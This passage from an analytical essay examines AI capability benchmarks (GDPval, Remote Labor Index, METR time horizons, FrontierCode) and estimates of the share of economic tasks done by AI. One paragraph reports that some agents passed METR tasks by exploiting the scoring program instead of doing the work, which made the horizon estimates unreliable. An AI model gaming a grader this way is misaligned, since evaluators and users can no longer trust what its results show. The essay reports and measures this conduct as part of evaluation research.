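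Marcus counted no more than two successes in the summer. A count of two or three still seems fair, depending mostly on how much help the models had with their discoveries, and several other tasks could change status as soon as a panel judged them. The two writing prizes seem furthest off. A claim in *Nature* holds that readers preferred literary texts by language models to those by human experts, but pleasing readers is easier than writing a prize-winning book.

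The list is also an odd test of general intelligence, because it mixes things most adults do, such as following a film, with things almost nobody ever does, such as the screenplay and the Nobel-calibre discovery. Nearly all people would fail at the last two, so an AI's failure to follow a film would be much stronger evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

### Why checkable answers help

On the tasks closest to completion, a program can usually tell whether the answer is right. This helps in training, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for success, and a proof checker can supply millions of accurate rewards without anyone reading a proof. It helps again when the model is at work. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts. The chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is

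1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

and the checker picks out the proof that works. Now suppose the task is a screenplay. The model again produces something excellent once in a thousand attempts, but the only available judge, who recognises all the excellent scripts, also approves 1% of the others. Among 10,000 drafts there will be about ten excellent ones and about 100 mediocre ones that the judge likes just as much. An approved draft is then excellent only about 9% of the time. The model is equally good at both tasks, but it looks like a genius at one and unreliable at the other.

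OpenAI's own releases show how much its results depend on formal checking. The company describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Maier reports that in October it withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which had a Lean version, after a sign error was found. Even a successful check covers only what someone has put into Lean. On 4 December OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spheres. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample to a famous conjecture, while the broader claim that infinitely many such spheres exist rests on the manuscripts. The Riemann project produced a correct proof but not a readable explanation, and no checker exists to test readability.

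The successes are still meaningful, because the number of possible arguments is far too large for blind search. A model needs some sense of which ideas are promising long before a checker can confirm anything, and that sense may well be useful elsewhere. Checkable answers alone are not enough, either. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how many independent rational solutions it has, and a computer can easily confirm these solutions once someone finds them. Yet AI-assisted searches this autumn raised the record only from 29 to 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, presented the race for the record as showing AI's current limits.

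Measurement is needed to show how much these results carry over to work without an automatic checker. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan already see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Most paid work is open-ended. There is no automatic checker for a sales plan, for example, so someone who knows the job has to read it.

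## Professional work done by AI and graded against people

OpenAI hired experienced professionals to do that kind of reading for GDPval, a benchmark named after gross domestic product. People with an average of 14 years' experience turned work from their own jobs into 1,320 tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product a professional made in response. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the example of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to write a price quote, which requires looking up health standards online. The tasks cover 44 mostly computer-based occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP.

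### Comparing two unlabelled pieces of work

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation ranked the AI's work against the human's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated at least as good as the professional's. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a single verdict means little, but each model received nine verdicts per task.

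By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures count ties in the model's favour, so a model that only matched the professionals would score somewhat above 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro's score was 60% wins and 14% ties. At that tie rate, two equally good professionals would each win 43% of the comparisons and score 57%. GPT-5.5 scored well above that and lost only about 15% of its comparisons. If the graders' preferences are a good guide to quality, AI had overtaken the experienced professionals in this test on self-contained office work by mid-2026.

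Some of the tasks have become easier with time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% are set at a moment that has since passed, such as a request for an analysis of the energy market in early 2025. A model with web access can now look up what happened.

Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were worse than that, including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so nearly 2% of everything it produced was catastrophic by these ratings.

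Somebody has to find those failures, and checking takes time. The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, GPT-5 about 4.5 minutes, and a reviewer 109 minutes. If an expert tries the model once and redoes the work whenever the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The model was 90 times as fast as the expert, but the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast once checking and repairs were included. If the model had GPT-5.5's share of wins and ties and the other numbers stayed the same, the process would be about 2.3 times as fast. Checking would then take up most of the time, and a better model would shorten it only if people came to trust the model.

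OpenAI's more recent announcements don't include this human comparison. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gives results on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval that Artificial Analysis runs with AI judges. GDPval-AA ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, human work scores about 1,000 on this scale, so both models' work should beat a professional's almost 99% of the time.

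That figure is hard to believe because the two methods disagree about models tested both ways. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,494 implies that it beats professionals 94% of the time, but human graders had it winning or tying only 84.9% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 962 implies 45%, but its human-graded score was 67.3%. Different harnesses may explain some of the disagreement. The comparison with humans has since become less direct, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* anchors the current version to a DeepSeek model. OpenAI listed no GDPval score of either kind in its September tables for GPT-6 Astra.

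### Whole projects from a freelance market

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients had already paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported the first results for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in *Remote Labor Index*. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, there are 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. They include a 3D model of earbuds with five animations, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost the client about $600.

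An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's work, as a reasonable client would. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% at the launch in October 2025. In results from mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 38 of 240 projects. The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5, but the difference hardly matters because, with so few projects, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 21%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

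More time and better tools explain part of the increase. According to Brand and Burnham, the original agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent also criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the first round of improvements to time and software, so the later models probably account for much of the increase.

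The Center for AI Safety published three of Fable 5's deliverables and thought a client would not accept any of them as finished. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. On another project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture should have come from its 3D model, which was malformed.

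An automated judge missed problems of this kind. The center calibrated the judge on older models and then tested it on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.25% and 8.33%. To detect the false bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI judges are bad at operating such software for the same reason that AI workers are. The judge did rank the models in roughly the right order. GDPval-AA may also rank models roughly correctly while missing flaws in their work, although its tasks involve less specialised software.

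The automation rate can be used to estimate whether trying AI first would save a client money. Suppose a client gives every project to Fable 5 first, spends the full $150 that the center allowed it, and hires a freelancer for $600 whenever the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is $150 + 0.842 × $600, or about $655, which is more than hiring the freelancer immediately. With Opus 4.8 and its $50 limit, the client would break even at $600. Neither figure includes the client's time checking the work. But actual spending was often below the limit, and some clients would pay a quarter of the price for slightly worse work, which the automation rate counts as failure.

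### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR expresses an AI system's ability as a length of time. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It doesn't measure how long the AI works, which is usually much less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps:

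1. Pay skilled people to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times for each task.
2. Run an AI agent six times on each task and let a program score the results.
3. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

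The curve can be written as

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

For GPT-5, METR found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out. Those two numbers make k about 0.81, which is enough to calculate the rest of the curve:

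| Required success rate | Human time for the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

An agent with an 80% success rate succeeds four times for every failure. Halving a task's length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by only about 1.76, so it takes nearly two and a half halvings to get from even odds to four to one. The last row is an extrapolation because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

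*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers an explanation for the decline. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, much longer than the 25 that METR found, so a constant risk of failure can't fully explain the decline. Tasks of equal length also differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

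In the first results, published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that METR often had to guess how long they would take people, and that the best models could already do most of the suite. METR (2026) had expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

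Cheating made the problem worse. Some agents pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated such runs. According to R&D World, the horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it left those runs out. The interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from less than two days of full-time work to more than five years. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

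The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times are systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another. METR also uses only the times of successful attempts, which understates the difficulty of tasks that people often fail. Including the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) adds that human time predicts AI difficulty well overall, but with a kink between two and 30 minutes. Doubling a horizon from five to ten minutes may therefore be a different amount of progress from doubling it from five to ten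 hours.

METR released a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version includes much longer tasks, some abilities are still improving exponentially, and models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The only standard for both tasks is people's opinions, but that is also true of much professional work.

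### Code that a maintainer would accept

Programs grade most of METR's tasks, and code can pass automated tests while being unpleasant to work with. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. The coding company Cognition built the FrontierCode benchmark around this difference. The benchmark grades an AI's change to a software project by whether the maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the project, would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

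In the procedure described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent gets a copy of a real open-source project and one reported problem to fix. Tests the agent hasn't seen show whether the fix works and whether it breaks anything else. A grading guide written by maintainers also covers style and the project's conventions, so a working fix can lose marks for being untidy.

In OpenAI's September comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5% on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.1, Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3%. Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%, lower than Fable 5, but the difference could be chance in a set this small. OpenAI had instructed Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and to write "clean, mergeable code", much as it does in its coding product.

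Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison. The benchmark changed, so the lower score doesn't mean that models got worse. It can't be compared with human performance until human engineers attempt the same problems under the same grading. Maintainers reject many human contributions, and a competent engineer new to a project might not score much above 50% either.

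### How a model can win comparisons and fail projects

GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons and in only 6.3% of freelance projects. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, helps to explain the gap. The company Mercor built it from tasks for investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Brand and Burnham compared all three in February 2026:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
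|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed | Only what is needed |
| Usual output | Office documents | Text answers | Images, 3D models, video, audio |
| Judge | Experts compare two deliverables | AI applies a list of criteria | People compare two deliverables |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length can't be the main reason the scores differ. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet models score far lower on it than on GDPval. Models did worse on longer GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline among its freelance projects. The models couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours. For this reason, the center doesn't calculate time horizons for the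 index.

Context has a clearer effect. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their length, removing details about where to find data and how to approach the job, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble identifying what it needed. Scores on APEX-Agents are probably lower because the relevant files are mixed with unrelated ones, although its creators also revised the tasks to make them harder for models. The freelance briefs in the Remote Labor Index come with the necessary files, so missing context explains less of the gap between its results and GDPval's.

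Tolerance for errors probably explains more. Suppose an agent gets each part of a job right 90% of the time, and mistakes in one part don't affect the others. It would complete a three-part memo without a mistake 73% of the time, but a 20-part animation only 12% of the time. Readers may also overlook a weak paragraph in a memo, whereas a client immediately notices if a video's sound is out of sync. The kind of output matters too, since the models are better with text than with 3D software.

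Both tests count a tie with the professional as success, but they may not apply the same standard. A grader who prefers one report to another may be responding to its layout, and Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how GDPval's graders were encouraged to think like paying customers. A freelance client needs files that open, match the brief and work in the next stage of production. The 84.9% and the 6.3% can therefore both be accurate, and neither is a general rate at which AI matches professionals.

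### Work that the tests leave out

In all three benchmarks, the agent gets one set of instructions and submits one result. A freelancer designing a ring would ask the client what she had in mind, show her a draft and revise it. An employee also knows which colleague to consult and what the company tried last year. METR compares AI with people who are new to a project, and it says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. GDPval also excludes tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, private data, proprietary software or communication with other people.

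The tests also leave out responsibility. An accountant who signs a set of accounts has to answer for them later, and clients pay partly for that. A benchmark counts a catastrophic mistake as one more loss, though it could cost more than all the successes saved. All four main tests also exclude physical work by design. GDPval, for example, covers occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks were digital.

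To show that AI is generally better than professionals, researchers would need to draw jobs at random from the whole range of paid work and fix the list in advance. AI systems, using robots for physical work, and ordinary working professionals would do the same jobs with the same access to clients, colleagues and records. The people who depend on the work would judge it without knowing who had done it, then judge it again months later, after hidden mistakes had had time to appear. The AI would have to do better in most occupations without making more serious mistakes. A smaller trial limited to computer work could start now, and the GDPval scores suggest that AI would do well in much of it. Even a clear win would not show how much work employers hand over to AI.

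## The share of the economy's tasks done by AI

The best-known figure for how much work AI might take over comes from a television interview in September 2025, when the editor-in-chief of the German newspaper *Die Welt* asked Altman what percentage of today's jobs would disappear. Altman said it was more useful to think about tasks, and that he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of "the tasks that happen in the economy today" in "the not very distant future" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

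Altman's sentence contains no date and no number of jobs, but news coverage soon added both. The headline of NDTV's *GPT-5 Smarter Than Me* (2025) said AI would replace "40% Jobs By 2030". Storyboard18 kept the word "tasks" but added the end of the decade as a date. The year came from a different answer, in which Altman said when he expected extraordinarily capable models. midian182, in *Sam Altman predicts Artificial General Intelligence by 2030*, was more careful and pointed out that Altman had answered a question about jobs with a figure for tasks. Fortune republished its September story in June 2026, which made a nine-month-old remark look new.

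When AI takes over 40% of tasks, the number of jobs lost can vary widely. Suppose ten clerks each lose 40% of their work to AI. If they all fill the free time with other work, no jobs disappear. If their employer regroups the remaining work, six clerks can do it and four jobs disappear. But regrouping may be impossible if each clerk works in a separate branch office that needs somebody at the counter.

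### Forty percent of what?

Altman refers to the economy of today, which fixes the list of tasks, but he doesn't say how to weight them. Take an office manager who has ten tasks and works 40 hours a week. AI takes over booking travel, filing expenses, writing minutes and ordering supplies, which together took six of those hours. AI now does 4 ÷ 10 = 40% of the job by count, but 6 ÷ 40 = 15% by time. The share by count also depends on how the list divides the work. If travel and expenses were a single entry, AI would have taken over three tasks out of nine, or 33%, though the work would be the same.

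Weighting by wages gives yet another answer. Suppose an economy has two workers, a clerk paid $20 an hour and a lawyer paid $100, who each work 40 hours. If AI takes over 20 hours of the clerk's work, it does 25% of the work measured by hours but 8% measured by wages. If it takes over 20 hours of the lawyer's work instead, its share is still 25% by hours but 42% by wages.

AI's share can be very large if the total includes the hours AI works. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. If all hours count equally, AI did 86% of the work. But nobody would have paid people to do everything those agents do. The agents also create work, since even non-technical employees would need half their week to read all the output of their Claude agents.

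A fixed task list also has a drawback, because it becomes a less accurate description of people's work over time. Most Americans farmed two centuries ago, and machines have since taken over most farm tasks. Measured by the task list of 1800, machines now do most of the economy's work, yet most adults have jobs. AI could reach 40% of today's tasks in the same way, with people moving to tasks that aren't on today's list. How painful that would be depends mainly on how fast it happened.

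### Could do, used for, no longer done by people

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* uses a nurse's job to show how differently AI can affect the tasks in one occupation. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, and it may chart vital signs or order supplies without her. At least three shares can be calculated from such a list: the tasks AI could do, the tasks people use it for, and the tasks people no longer do. Altman's phrase "get done by AI" sounds like the last of these, but many of the figures quoted to support it measure what AI could do.

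Researchers define an occupation's theoretical exposure as the share of its tasks that AI could do. The usual ratings come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had people and a language model rate tasks from their official descriptions. A task counted as exposed if a model could at least halve the time it takes without a loss of quality. A task can therefore be fully exposed even though a person still does it, as when a lawyer uses AI to draft a contract in one hour instead of two.

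Observed exposure is the share of tasks for which people use AI. Anthropic calculates it by matching conversations with Claude to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. A match doesn't show that Claude did the task well, so in January 2026 Anthropic weighted tasks by how often Claude succeeded at them and how much they mattered to the job. This changed the ranking of occupations. Claude could do large parts of some jobs, including those of data entry keyers and database architects.

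The number of tasks that people no longer do is the hardest to measure, because usage records don't show what would have happened without AI. A manager who asks AI for a market analysis may be replacing an analyst, saving herself an evening, or getting something she would otherwise have gone without. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* describes a survey that comes closer. Of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. This is evidence of displacement, but it counts workers rather than tasks, so someone who used to send out one translation a year counts as much as someone who has stopped using freelancers altogether.

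### About one task in seventy

In June Anthropic (2026) published the latest edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. Much of that use isn't paid work. About 35% of chat conversations were personal on weekdays, and just under 50% at weekends. In 93% of conversations Claude produced something identifiable, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%).

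Counting conversations raises the problem of weights again, because a recipe counts as much as a working app. Conversations that build apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. People also hand over more of the work in some products than in others. In chat, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the median is a single instruction, so the work looks much more like a task a person no longer does.

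For the June edition, Anthropic also surveyed users and linked about 9,700 responses to records of how the same people used Claude between mid-May and early June. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The respondents are a poor sample of the workforce, because about 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up only 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women. Still, in nearly every kind of job, they reported that AI could do more than Anthropic had observed it doing, so the usage data may understate what AI can do. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks AI could do today about ten percentage points lower than beginners did. Experienced workers may know more about what their jobs require, or beginners may get the tasks that are easiest to hand over to AI.

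Official surveys measure how many businesses use AI. The US Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used it in late 2025, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Both figures are far higher than any sensible estimate of the share of tasks done by AI, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for only one task.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, combine the two kinds of data:

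task share = tasks AI affects × fraction of their instances done with AI

An instance is a single performance of a task, such as one contract review. The paper measures the first factor as the share of working time spent on tasks with significant Claude use, and counts a task at half when Claude only assists. The result is 22% in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), 1% in all others, and 14% overall. The paper adjusts the Census figures down to 10% for the second factor, because firms that have adopted AI use it on few tasks and only some of the time. The product is 0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4%, or about one task in seventy.

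The 10% is a judgement, and the estimate rises or falls in proportion to it. Replacing it with the 32% of workers whose firms use AI would give a share of 4.5%, which is surely too high. The 14% is too low, because it relies on late-2025 data from one company's product and counts lightly used tasks as zero. Roughly half of the use of Claude's chat product, and three-quarters of the use of Claude by other companies' software, looks like delegation of a whole task, so AI may have done around 1% of the economy's tasks outright in mid-2026. NDTV reported that Altman gave the same figure in 2025, but the televised interview doesn't include that statement. Even if the true share is three times as high, AI would need to do ten times as much as it does now to reach the lower end of Altman's range.

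### Forecasts with deadlines

Dario Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) worded it. He expected companies to stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace employees with AI agents. The word "could" makes the forecast hard to disprove, but the forecast period ends in May 2030. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, a month after that period began.

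Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that Amodei has since described the effect in different ways. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he argued more mildly that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job" and becomes about ten times as productive. He was invoking the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. The argument works if customers want ten times as much, but if they want only twice as much, the job needs 80% fewer people. In June he again warned that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

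Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave a much shorter timeline in February 2026. He predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks" and said that most of the tasks people such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers do at a computer "will be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Fortune (2026) reports the same timeline, which ends between February and August 2027.

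Suleyman predicted both human-level performance and full automation. The GDPval results suggest that the first may come true for self-contained office tasks, but the second depends on how much office work AI actually does. By the method of Korinek and colleagues, AI did about 2% of the tasks in cognitive occupations in mid-2026 (0.22 × 0.10), so passing 50% would take more than a twentyfold increase in about a year. The computer work Suleyman had in mind is a narrower category with heavier AI use, so the gap there is smaller, but it would have to be far smaller for his deadline to be realistic.

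### What economists expect

Economists have mostly published effects on output, which they get from a task share in one more step. To a first approximation, the rise in productivity is

labour's share of income × task share × saving on each task

Suppose AI does 12% of the economy's tasks, labour receives 60% of income, and the saving is 0.45 in natural logarithms, which means a worker using AI gets 57% more done. Productivity then rises by 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 3.2%. For mid-2026, with a task share of 1.4% and savings between 0.30 and 0.45, the formula gives a gain of 0.25% to 0.38% since 2024. A gain that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in national statistics.

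Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate economist at MIT, produced the best-known low estimate in 2024. Roughly 20% of tasks looked exposed to AI, and he assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that by average cost savings of 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early trials had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and check.

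Acemoglu's critics mostly accept the formula and dispute the inputs. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for its own custom system, whereas a language model costs a few dollars and can attempt almost any office task. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used other readings of the evidence in the same calculation and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu also made his estimate before agents could work for hours on their own, and he left out faster scientific research. If the share rose in a straight line to 4.6% by 2034, it would be about 1% now. The measured 1.4% is only a little higher, so usage so far doesn't refute him. But adoption tends to start slowly and then speed up, so a small share in the third year is also what one would expect if the share later grew much larger.

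Some estimates published before Acemoglu's were more optimistic. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a March 2023 forecast from Goldman Sachs that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, substituting for 7% of US employment, complementing 63% and leaving 30% unaffected. Two months later, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek suggested 2.8 points. They noted that AI could perform half or more of the tasks of up to 49% of workers, which is another estimate of AI's potential that is easy to mistake for a forecast.

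The 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues presents three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The scenarios show which assumptions each forecast needs. The fourth row below is the task share multiplied by the fraction of that work AI does alone.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of their instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
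| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of all tasks AI does alone | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Employment in cognitive occupations since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The lower end of Altman's range appears only in the extreme scenario. All the tasks AI affects in this model are in cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers, so 40% of the economy's tasks would be nearly two-thirds of the work in those occupations. Amodei's 10–20% unemployment also appears only in the extreme scenario. Acemoglu's estimate is close to the modest scenario. The public's expectations fall between the modest and extreme scenarios. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August, the median answers implied that AI would affect 44% of tasks by 2030 and that people would use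 it for 40% of that work, or about 18% of all tasks.

Several economists who read a draft of the paper disagreed with parts of it. Some thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which makes it a better guide to 2030 than to an undated "not very distant future".

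### Less hiring of young people, few layoffs

If AI were taking over many tasks, the effect might appear in employment records. Three studies from the second half of 2026 looked for it by comparing occupations more exposed to AI with those less exposed.

Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The study, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", also found no widespread job losses. Their earlier work, from 2025, used payroll records to compare workers within the same firm, which rules out the explanation that exposed workers happened to be in firms that were doing badly. In October the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total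 employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which suggests another cause, perhaps a weak economy.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, compared unemployment instead and, according to Lichtenberg, found no relative rise among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude. This is awkward for Amodei, his chief executive, though McCrory also reported weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs. The two results are compatible. If young people in highly exposed jobs were 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them would be about 0.4% of all jobs. Some of the missing workers would also have found other work or stayed at university, and students who aren't looking for a job don't count as unemployed.

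Interviews with employers are consistent with this. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies probably adopted AI earlier than most, so their experience may be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere. But it may not spread if they adopted AI early because their work suited it unusually well. The interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI, which takes time.

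None of these studies can establish what share of tasks AI does, because the same share can have very different effects on employment. Suppose AI takes over 20% of the work on each tax return at a firm with ten accountants. If the firm prepares the same number of returns, it needs eight accountants. If lower prices attract 25% more customers, it still needs ten (0.8 × 1.25 × 10). If it freezes hiring and waits for people to leave, it may have nine next year, and the missing accountant will be a young one it didn't hire. An economist who saw only the headcount could not infer the 20% figure. Similarly, in the substantial scenario above, AI does 12% of all tasks, but cognitive employment falls by only 3.9%.

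A further weakness of comparing exposed occupations with others is that AI affects the others too. Workers who leave exposed jobs compete for jobs in other occupations, and customers who save money on accountants spend it elsewhere. Employers also began hiring fewer young people in late 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology firms, which have many of the exposed jobs, were shrinking after the pandemic.

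Korinek and colleagues conclude that the quiet labour market is equally consistent with AI's effects being small and staying small, and with this being the very beginning of a large change. Their scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. A better test would follow the same tasks in the same firms over several years and record who or what did each one. Neither payroll records nor AI usage logs can provide this, because payroll records cover only people and wages, and usage logs omit the work people do themselves.

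### What a 40% share would do to output

Suppose Altman is right, and take the most generous version of his remark, in which AI does 40% of all working hours for nothing. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 60. If everyone displaced finds equally productive work in the remaining tasks, output per hour rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 1.67

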